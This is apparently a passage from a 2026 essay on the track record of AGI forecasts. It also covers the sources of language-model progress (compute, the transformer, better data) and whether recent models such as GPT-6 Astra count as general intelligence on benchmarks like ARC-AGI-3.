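These answers are hard to use as forecasts of AGI. Jeff Hawkins said the singularity would never happen, but by "singularity" he meant runaway growth in intelligence. He did expect people to build machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly. The editors had also picked people for their prominence, and several, such as an investor in start-ups and the head of a chip company, did no AI research.

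In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to consider the "nature and timing" of possible successes. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Sebastian Thrun, Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the group was generally skeptical of a coming singularity, an "intelligence explosion," and people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale.

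This describes the mood of the meeting but gives no date. The members were leading researchers in established parts of the field, and Horvitz had not invited the futurists whose claims the panel was assessing. They knew the methods of the time very well, but they had a reason to protect the field from another round of hype. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that warnings from outside AI had seemed alarmist and perhaps overhyped. Five years after the panel, he saw many researchers changing their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

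### The AGI enthusiasts

A survey from 2009 had the opposite bias. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the answers of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers who wanted to build AGI. Eleven were at universities, including six PhD students, and 17 of the 21 were doing AI research.

According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would pass a Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts warns that people who attend an AGI conference are probably much more optimistic than other experts. Even so, the median respondent was far less confident of an early date than Legg, who had given only about a 5% chance that human-level AI would arrive after 2036.

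The respondents disagreed about the order in which AI would reach different goals. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test has to hide its superior abilities. Another thought a program might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader. This disagreement makes any single date for "human-level AI" hard to interpret.

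Goertzel and colleagues also asked how much sooner AGI would arrive if somebody spent $100 billion a year on it. (A typo gave some respondents $1 billion instead.) The estimates changed by only a few years. Many respondents thought, as McCarthy did, that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and some thought that so much money would slow the work down. They were probably sincere, since they would have benefited from the money.

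Müller and Bostrom's later survey shows how much the choice of respondents matters, even when everyone is asked the same question. They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Answers | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
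| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

The AGI enthusiasts and the most cited authors gave dates for human-level AI that were only ten years apart. This suggests that much of the pessimism at AI@50 came from the wording of the question. But most of the most cited authors didn't answer, and those who thought the subject was silly may have been the least likely to reply.

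### How good were the forecasts?

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, studied 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI from 1950 to 2012. The predicted dates varied widely, with no sign of converging. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of the forecasters predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, and forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern.

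Legg's most likely year was 16 years ahead and his mean 19, so his forecast fits the pattern. For decades, people with quite different reasons had predicted human-level AI about as far ahead. This doesn't make his forecast wrong, and it counts in his favor that he had named 2025 when it was more than 25 years away and kept to it for a decade. I. J. Good, by contrast, moved his date later as it approached.

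Armstrong and colleagues had reasons to expect experts to predict AGI poorly. Experts judge well when they face the same kind of task repeatedly, get quick feedback, and can break the problem into parts, but someone predicting AGI gets almost no feedback. Armstrong and colleagues recommended relying on explicit models instead of an expert's overall impression, although a model like the one for emulation still depends on someone's judgment about each step.

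They also distinguished *grind*, which is work that people can finish with enough effort, from *insight*, which needs an unexpected idea. Managers can often predict grind quite well. As an example of insight, they asked how anyone would predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. This conjecture about prime numbers dates from 1859 and was still unproved when they wrote. If AGI required insight, forecasters should have given much wider ranges than Legg did. They thought emulation was one of the few routes for which anyone had made a convincing case that grind would be enough.

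Kurzweil did better than most forecasters on smaller questions. Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them. Of their assessments, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were unclear. The researchers considered this impressive for specific predictions made ten years ahead. But Kurzweil himself counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, so they trusted his trend lines more than his judgment.

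However, the collection of dated forecasts is weak evidence of what most researchers expected. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that about 70% of the forecasts in a version of it came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger had interviewed. Contractors for Yudkowsky's institute had assembled the original collection, and they may have found mostly forecasts already known in their own circles. For 1971 to 1992 they found only three forecasts, all based on the growth of computing power. Most researchers apparently published no date.

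Surveys avoid some of this bias, but their results have not been stable. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed people who had answered a 2016 survey and found that their combined date for a 50% chance of human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The date then moved earlier. AI Impacts lists 2060 from its 2022 survey and 2047 from its 2023 survey, which had 1,714 respondents.

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that recent forecasters had mostly expected too little. The public and "superforecasters," generalists with excellent forecasting records, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion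 in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counts $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, yet predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and reports that models had reached 94% by September.

These forecasts covered only a short period, and the forecasters could see the latest results, but AI still progressed faster than they predicted. This is good evidence against assuming, from the failures of the 1960s, that forecasts about AI are always too optimistic. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a model can master a benchmark without being able to do everything that people can.

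Among the dates from the 2000s, the very late ones have held up worst so far. Forecasters on Metaculus now give a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, far earlier than Aaronson or Hofstadter expected. Legg's most likely year has passed, and people disagree about whether today's systems count as AGI, but his range has ten years left. Even if AGI clearly arrives within that range, Shulman's objection will stand, because a single event can't show whether Legg was right in 2009 to be more confident than someone who gave the same years only a 50% chance.

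## What produced the progress since: ideas, small improvements or computing power

Large language models such as GPT-4 have come closer to general ability than any program of the 2000s. Researchers can retrain older designs and change one ingredient at a time, so they can now partly measure what people in the 2000s had to guess.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training it reads a passage and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Its error, or *loss*, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. A probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 50% gives 0.7. A method called *backpropagation* calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly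 to reduce the loss. It repeats this over trillions of words, and no programmer enters any grammar or facts.

After this stage, called *pretraining*, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. They also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.

Pretraining takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of words or pieces of words in the training text. Predicting a word takes about two operations per parameter, and backpropagation takes about four more. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion words therefore takes about 6 × 10^22 operations.

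### Dividing the credit

A *gain in algorithmic efficiency* is the factor by which a new method reduces the computing needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 10^22 operations to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2.5 × 10^21, the gain is 4. If the developers also use ten times as much computing, they get the result that the old method would have given with 40 times as much. Researchers call this combined quantity *effective compute*. Because the two factors multiply, we can divide the credit by taking logarithms. The better method accounts for log 4 / log 40, or 38%, and the extra computing for the other 62%.

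In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this idea to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which loss falls as models and training data grow, and in which each year has the same effect as a somewhat larger model and somewhat more data. They found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Between 2014 and 2023, better methods had the same effect as about 22,000 times more computing, while actual computing grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in actual computing accounts for 58% of the combined increase.

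Ho and colleagues estimated that the *transformer*, the network design behind nearly all current language models, contributed a factor of only 7.2. That is about a fifth of the gain from better methods, again measured in logarithms. The other four-fifths, a factor of about 3,000, seemed to have come from a steady flow of other improvements, much as Hanson would have expected. But the researchers never saw a 22,000-fold gain between any two models in their data, and they warned that some improvements might help large models more than small ones.

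### One large change and many small ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small networks with and without changes such as newer ways of encoding word order or adjusting the parameters. Most changes cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the older design, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

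The older design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. A transformer can look back at all the earlier words directly. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. It needed about 8 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the roughly 10^22 operations used to train a notable model in 2023, they estimated that the switch to early transformers reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352.

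The other change that mattered more at large scale was a correction to the rule for dividing extra computing between a larger model and more text. The rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020 put too much into the model. In 2022 a DeepMind team training a model called Chinchilla found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in computing should go to a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from this correction at a factor of 3.7.

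Altogether they could account for a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer contributed 72% of this, and the transformer and Chinchilla together contributed 88%. The table combines these results with those of Ho and colleagues.

| Source of progress, up to 2023 | Factor | Share of the gain from better methods | Share of all progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing | 1,000,000 | | 58% |
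| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 59% | 25% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 13% | 5% |
| Other changes they counted | 2.6 | 10% | 4% |
| Unexplained | 6.5 | 19% | 8% |

Even if small innovations produced all of the unexplained part, one large innovation would still have supplied well over half of the gain from better methods. That share is close to the 61% that the largest of 1,000 innovations supplies under the steepest of the three power laws used earlier to compare Yudkowsky with Hanson.

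The result also explains how one idea can look like a steady series of new ideas. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as *C*^−α for LSTMs and faster, as *C*^−β, for transformers, where *C* is the amount of computing. The transformer's advantage then grows as *C*^(β/α − 1). Gundlach and colleagues calculate that when computing grows 4.1-fold a year, the measured gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. That implies an exponent of about 0.35, so every tenfold increase in computing multiplies the advantage by about 2.2. If nobody had invented anything since the transformer, someone who compared each year's best model with an LSTM would still report rapid progress in algorithms, while someone who compared it with an ordinary transformer would report none.

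The shares in the table are therefore not fixed amounts that each input would have supplied alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until there is enough computing power to exploit it. In that case, there is no useful way to divide the progress between the two, because the developers needed both.

A serious weakness of these experiments is that their LSTMs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend by about five powers of ten. Researchers have also spent years learning how to tune transformers, and a similar effort might have improved LSTMs. On the other hand, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that one of the supposedly small changes, the *mixture of experts*, may be large. In this design, only some parts of the network process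 each word. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a factor of 2, but two other teams estimated 7 and 20, with larger benefits for larger models.

If large improvements are hard to see in small experiments, faster hardware also helps people find ideas. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so someone would probably notice. This supports Legg's view that faster computers help researchers find the right algorithms.

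### Better data

Neither study separates better algorithms from better training text. Ho, who led the 2024 study, has since changed his interpretation of such results. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he guesses that the computing power needed for a given capability now falls about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks much of the difference came from better data, and much of the rest from a few changes that matter more at large scale. He also accepts that his earlier method, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, could have been badly wrong.

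To test the effect of data directly, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using combinations of published recipes from 2019 to 2025 and public collections of text from the same years. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 text consisted of passages that a program had been trained to pick out as likely to improve a model. With 10^19 operations, the newer text reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipe by a factor of 3.7. Using both reduced it by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 we get by multiplying the two factors.

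This experiment compares only transformers, so it leaves out the largest change in the table. Patel and Han also think it understates the contribution of work on models, much of which made more computing power usable by keeping very large training runs from breaking down. Their models were tiny by current standards, and careful selection of text may matter less for large ones.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) breaks down the fall in the cost of training a model like GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026, Andrej Karpathy could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, fitting the software to the hardware 2.5, and better data 8, which multiply to 600. He thinks learning algorithms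 have improved less than tenfold in total since the transformer. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, but his breakdown agrees fairly well with the experiments.

Some of the better data comes from other models. In *distillation*, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance at 3% of its training cost. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so distillation does more to make an existing ability cheaper than to create a new one.

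The best models depend even more on computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The computing power used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to computing power. A tenfold increase in it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

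Small improvements mattered much more for cheap models. Among major developers, the computing needed to reach a low score on the test fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues also compared models within companies. After they allowed for computing and release date, models near the top of the range used computing 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. Tuning and specialization probably explain some of this gap, so engineering skill matters a lot to anyone with a fixed budget.

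Most of these studies leave out post-training, where the largest recent change happened. In 2024 developers began to use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding by Ho and Arden Berg that on some benchmarks this was as big an improvement as the transformer. It looks like a second large innovation, but it needed a good model to start from, because a model that solves one problem in a million, rather than one in ten, gets almost no rewards to learn from. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, therefore partly credits better pretraining data for reasoning models too.

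### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who co-developed temporal-difference learning, argued from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a task into their programs. In his account, this is satisfying and helps at first, but progress levels off, and then someone succeeds with a general method that makes better use of growing computing power. He had two such methods in mind, search and learning.

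His examples cover several fields. In chess, programs designed around human understanding of the game lost to deep search on special hardware. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, except that the winning programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, hand-designed features gave way to features that networks learned themselves.

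Sutton's argument explains why many engineering hacks did not last, but he doesn't claim that computing power is enough. LSTMs were also a general learning method, and they would have gained much less from the same computers. He recommends looking for methods that keep improving as computing power grows, and finding them takes ideas.

People who emphasize engineering can object that general methods need much specific work. *Large language models are general but not that general* describes how a leading laboratory may have to find or generate large amounts of data to make a model do well in some niche of health care or finance. According to Byrnes, companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts. This work resembles Lenat's project more than Sutton's ideal. Sutton wanted AI that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered," but language models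 contain a huge amount of what people have discovered.

The resemblance to Cyc is only partial, because a network can generalize from an expert's examples to cases that nobody entered. Some of the handwork may also lose its value as computing power grows. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering out poor text helps when computing power is scarce, but that developers with enough of it do best when they filter nothing. If this holds for the largest models, it is a good example of Sutton's lesson.

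Sutton also separated the contents of minds, which he considered endlessly complex, from the methods that can discover those contents. Yudkowsky and Hanson could then each be partly right, because a mind's knowledge may be a mass of separate facts, like the telephone directory, even if its learning method is closer to a single general rule, like the one for carrying in addition.

### Did understanding have to come first?

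Yudkowsky had also claimed that researchers could not get around their ignorance of intelligence with more data, faster computers or a clever training scheme. Language models are strong evidence against this. Their developers understand the training procedure but can explain only part of what the trained network does. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes capabilities advancing faster than the theory needed to understand them, because developers can train directly toward whatever they measure.

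One experiment closely resembles the parable about addition. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reported training a small transformer on sums that wrap around after 112, as hours on a clock wrap around after 12. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it only memorized these, but after much more training it also got the others right. The researchers analyzed the network and found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by combining rotations. Nobody had programmed this method into the network, and its designers understood it only after the network had learned it.

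Defenders of the argument from insight can reply that backpropagation and the transformer were key insights. *AI Generations* (2025) argues that deep learning could not have happened without the algorithmic groundwork of earlier decades. Backpropagation is a good example, since one rule replaces the separate adjustments that programmers would otherwise have to make by hand. But it was well known by 1986, so it can't be the insight that researchers were missing in 2008. A lack of computers and data was the main thing keeping them from using it at scale, as Moravec might have said.

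The transformer came later, and the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it mattered a great deal. But the Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 were trying to translate text better and train networks faster, and did not start from a theory of intelligence. This reply therefore supports the claim that progress needs a few big ideas, but not the claim that people must understand intelligence before they can build it.

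Kaplan's rule, which Chinchilla corrected, shows that people can make a lot of progress without much theory, but less efficiently. The rule came from measurements on models that were too small, among other mistakes. Developers who followed it wasted some of their computing power but still built much better models than before. Similarly, researchers long thought that a simple method of adjusting parameters was inherently worse for transformers than a popular alternative called Adam. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a later study found that the right settings nearly closed the gap.

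Yudkowsky had accepted that someone could build intelligence without understanding it by using enormous resources, as evolution did. Language models do use a lot of data and computing, but training them takes far less computing than rerunning evolution would. The largest models of 2024 took about 10^25 operations to train, while estimates for rerunning evolution start at 10^41.

Another reply is that programs nobody understands may be unreliable. Someone who knows the rule for carrying can be sure that a calculator will correctly add two numbers nobody has tried before, which testing alone can't establish. Tests of language models are also far less complete than tests of calculators, and Ho notes that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real use. This is a good reason to want understanding, but it concerns how far people can trust an intelligent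 machine, not whether they can build one.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson said later

In 2008 Yudkowsky scorned people's hopes for neural networks. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he had expected larger transformers to go, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. In a TED talk the same year, he said that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, and guessed that something smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers."

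So he still counts progress in large insights, but he now allows that none may be missing, a big change from his earlier guess of about ten. He also concedes that developers could reach superhuman intelligence without the understanding he once thought they needed. Some of his defenders say he was mainly wrong about timing, because neural networks looked so unimpressive in 2008 that almost nobody expected them to work soon. That is a fair account of the mood, but the parable had criticized the approach itself, not just the timing.

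Hanson changed his mind less. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he still thought that AI was at least a century away and that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general. He agreed that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, was an unusually large step. But he thought that computer science had produced steps of that size throughout the previous seventy years.

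*This Time Isn't Different*, an older blog post by Hanson, made a similar argument about jobs. People were excited about cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data, but Hanson said that most earlier booms had these too. He argued that if the machine ability needed to replace workers varies between jobs by many powers of ten, even exponential progress will replace them slowly. The argument depends on how fast the exponential growth is. Ho and colleagues estimate that effective compute grew by about ten powers of ten between 2014 and 2023. Nobody knows how to convert that into jobs, but at that rate even a very wide spread between jobs would not guarantee centuries of slow change.

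One reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning could not work at all, because each skill would need its own engineering. Hanson might not accept that reading, and the laborious data work for particular fields gives his view some support. But a single training method now produces translation, programming and conversation in the same network, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mind consists of thousands of separately invented tools.

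Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of large innovations with a big effect on performance could change his view. The transformer is a good candidate. The experiments that measured how its advantage grows came out six years after the interview, and they suggest he might not have noticed a jump because most of the benefit arrived gradually, as developers bought more computing power. One big idea thus produced the kind of smooth progress he expected from thousands of small ones.

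## Whether today's systems are general

Language models count against the argument from insight only if they are general. If they are just very large narrow programs, the argument could still be right.

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Within days, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test.

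### What people meant by "general"

Shane Legg suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" around 2001, in an email discussion about a title for what became Goertzel and Pennachin's book. This account comes from 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site about why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI. A physicist, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in 1997, but hardly anyone noticed. People still disagreed about what a general machine has to do. Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed in 2005 that it should be able to do the jobs people do for pay, while others had different abilities in mind.

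| Ability | What someone in the 2000s asked for |
|---|---|
| Handling a wide range of tasks | Kapor and Kurzweil: two hours of conversation with judges who can bring up anything |
| Doing paid work | Nilsson: the jobs people do for a living |
| Learning new skills | Goertzel and Pennachin: solving problems unknown when the system was created |
| Being reliable | Horvitz: coping with conditions the programmers had not foreseen |
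| Acting in the physical world | Brooks: handling things like a six-year-old |

OpenAI's own definition, from its 2018 charter, is similar to Nilsson's. It requires highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google cares mainly about the range of tasks a system can attempt. He told the journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that generality is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. He thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general, because predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that a model can then attempt almost anything. He and Peter Norvig made the same claim in a 2023 essay.

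If range is enough, it's hard to deny that language models are general. The other four tests are harder.

### From the Riemann hypothesis to office work

Armstrong and colleagues had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it found with the company's model, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach but said that Claude was far ahead by the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

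Programmers use the same family of models to write software. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory was no evidence of general ability. A family of models that can prove a famous theorem and also write ordinary programs is much better evidence. It is weaker evidence that the models can work independently because, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), people still choose the problems and supply the first strategies.

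Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well, because a computer can check the answers during training. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?"), reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office routines, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks. 吴 concludes that Astra can match or beat people when the rules are clear and the answers checkable, but often fails when the work is long and the goal is vague. The 虎嗅网 essay describes an AI running a small shop in San Francisco by itself, which fell behind on the rent, approved time off too freely, and lost $62,000 in four months.

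The best figures on paid work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how AI agents help the company's own researchers. They are more convincing than exam results because they cover real jobs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October finished without help an estimated 46% of jobs that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For jobs of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March share for the shorter jobs.

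OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they handed over, so some of the improvement could come from better delegation. The success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems, but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

The length of a job seems to affect agents' success less than it would if they had the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work. With a constant risk, agents that finish 46% of jobs should finish about 21% of jobs twice as long (0.46 × 0.46), but OpenAI's figure is 35%. According to 虎嗅网, Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is good enough, but only for about 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80%. A constant risk would give almost four hours at 80%. The likely explanation for both results is that some kinds of work are easy for agents at almost any length, while other kinds are hard even when the job is short.

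The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. A tool can have that much economic value and still need people to direct it. OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. It also published no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks, so EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) treats whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI as an open question.

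### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its test ARC-AGI-3, a program enters an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions. It has to explore, work out the goal, build a model of the rules, and plan. People can solve all the games.

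ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The second setup seems fairer for comparisons with people, who don't lose their train of thought between moves, but its score measures the model and the adapter together. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with an adapter, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

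This is close to what Goertzel and Pennachin asked for, since nobody had trained Astra on these particular games. But the games are small worlds with exact rules, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Astra also discards the compact shorthand it invents for each game's rules, so it can't use what it learned in one game to help with the next.

### Failing at easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions cover 136 tasks, each in four versions that differ in details such as names or layout. The researchers gave every question to each of 18 models six times.

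Their strictest score is the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it answers each of a family's four versions four times. If *c* of the six recorded answers to a version were correct, the chance that four picked at random are all correct is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. That is 1 if all six were correct, 1/3 if five were, and 1/15 if four were. The family's score is the product of the results for its four versions, so one wrong answer out of 24 lowers it from 1 to 1/3.

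The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the strict score. The table shows four of them, including the original Astra, along with the best Claude model.

| Model | Single try | All sixteen right | All sixteen right, math and symbols | All sixteen right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
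| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

Some drop in score is inevitable when one wrong answer in sixteen counts as a failure. If mistakes fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. In most families where one of the top twelve models made a mistake, all its mistakes were on one of the four versions. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, but the models made very few mistakes on the other three.

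So the models usually have the ability that a question requires, but get some detail of one version wrong. In only 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed. This looks a bit like the playback that Yudkowsky complained about.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one screening model had failed it, so the 86% doesn't estimate everyday reliability. People working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original versions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Each person answered a question only once, so we don't know how people would do on the strict score.

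But people and models do badly on different kinds of questions. In the larger set of candidate questions, people did worst on math and logic and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, and extra reasoning hardly helped with these. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its strict score on math and symbols rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

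*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls this uneven profile "jagged." Jaggedness differs from the fragility of expert systems. Doctors could learn MYCIN's limits because it only had rules about certain infections, but a language model has no such clear boundary. It can answer three versions of a question correctly, then fail a fourth with little warning.

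### Schank's specialists

Schank predicted separate "specialized intelligences" for fields such as shipping, sales and foreign policy, instead of machines like us. He thought these specialized systems would make lousy companions.

He was wrong about the division of labor, because developers did not have to build a separate system for each industry. A company can now give its accident records and its sales records to the same model, and then ask it to fix a program or discuss a novel. Specialized programs still matter, especially for physical tasks such as driving.

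Schank was closer to the truth in saying that intelligent machines would not be like people. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still miscount mugs has a very unhuman mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Whether Schank's prediction about his own lifetime came true depends on the definition of AGI. When he died in January 2023, AGI had already arrived by Agüera y Arcas's standard, but not by most of the others in the table.

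### What the skeptics think is missing

Legg falls between the two camps. In a Google DeepMind podcast in December 2025, he gave a 50% chance that "minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, would arrive by 2028. That was also the mean of his 2009 forecast. He thought existing models were still weak at visual reasoning and continual learning, and the 2026 results showed both weaknesses again.

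The Decoder article *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reports that a growing number of researchers consider language models a dead end for general intelligence and want new architectures. These researchers disagree about what is missing.

Richard Sutton thinks today's systems lack the ability to learn from experience. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate what people say, have no real goals in the world, and don't learn from what happens to them once they are in use. Newer results partly address this, since reinforcement learning gives models something like goals, and Astra worked out unfamiliar games from the consequences of its own moves. But models still lack the lasting kind of learning Sutton wants. Researchers have started to measure progress toward it with *EdgeBench* (2026), which tests how well agents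 learn from experience on 134 tasks, each with at least 12 hours of work and plenty of feedback.

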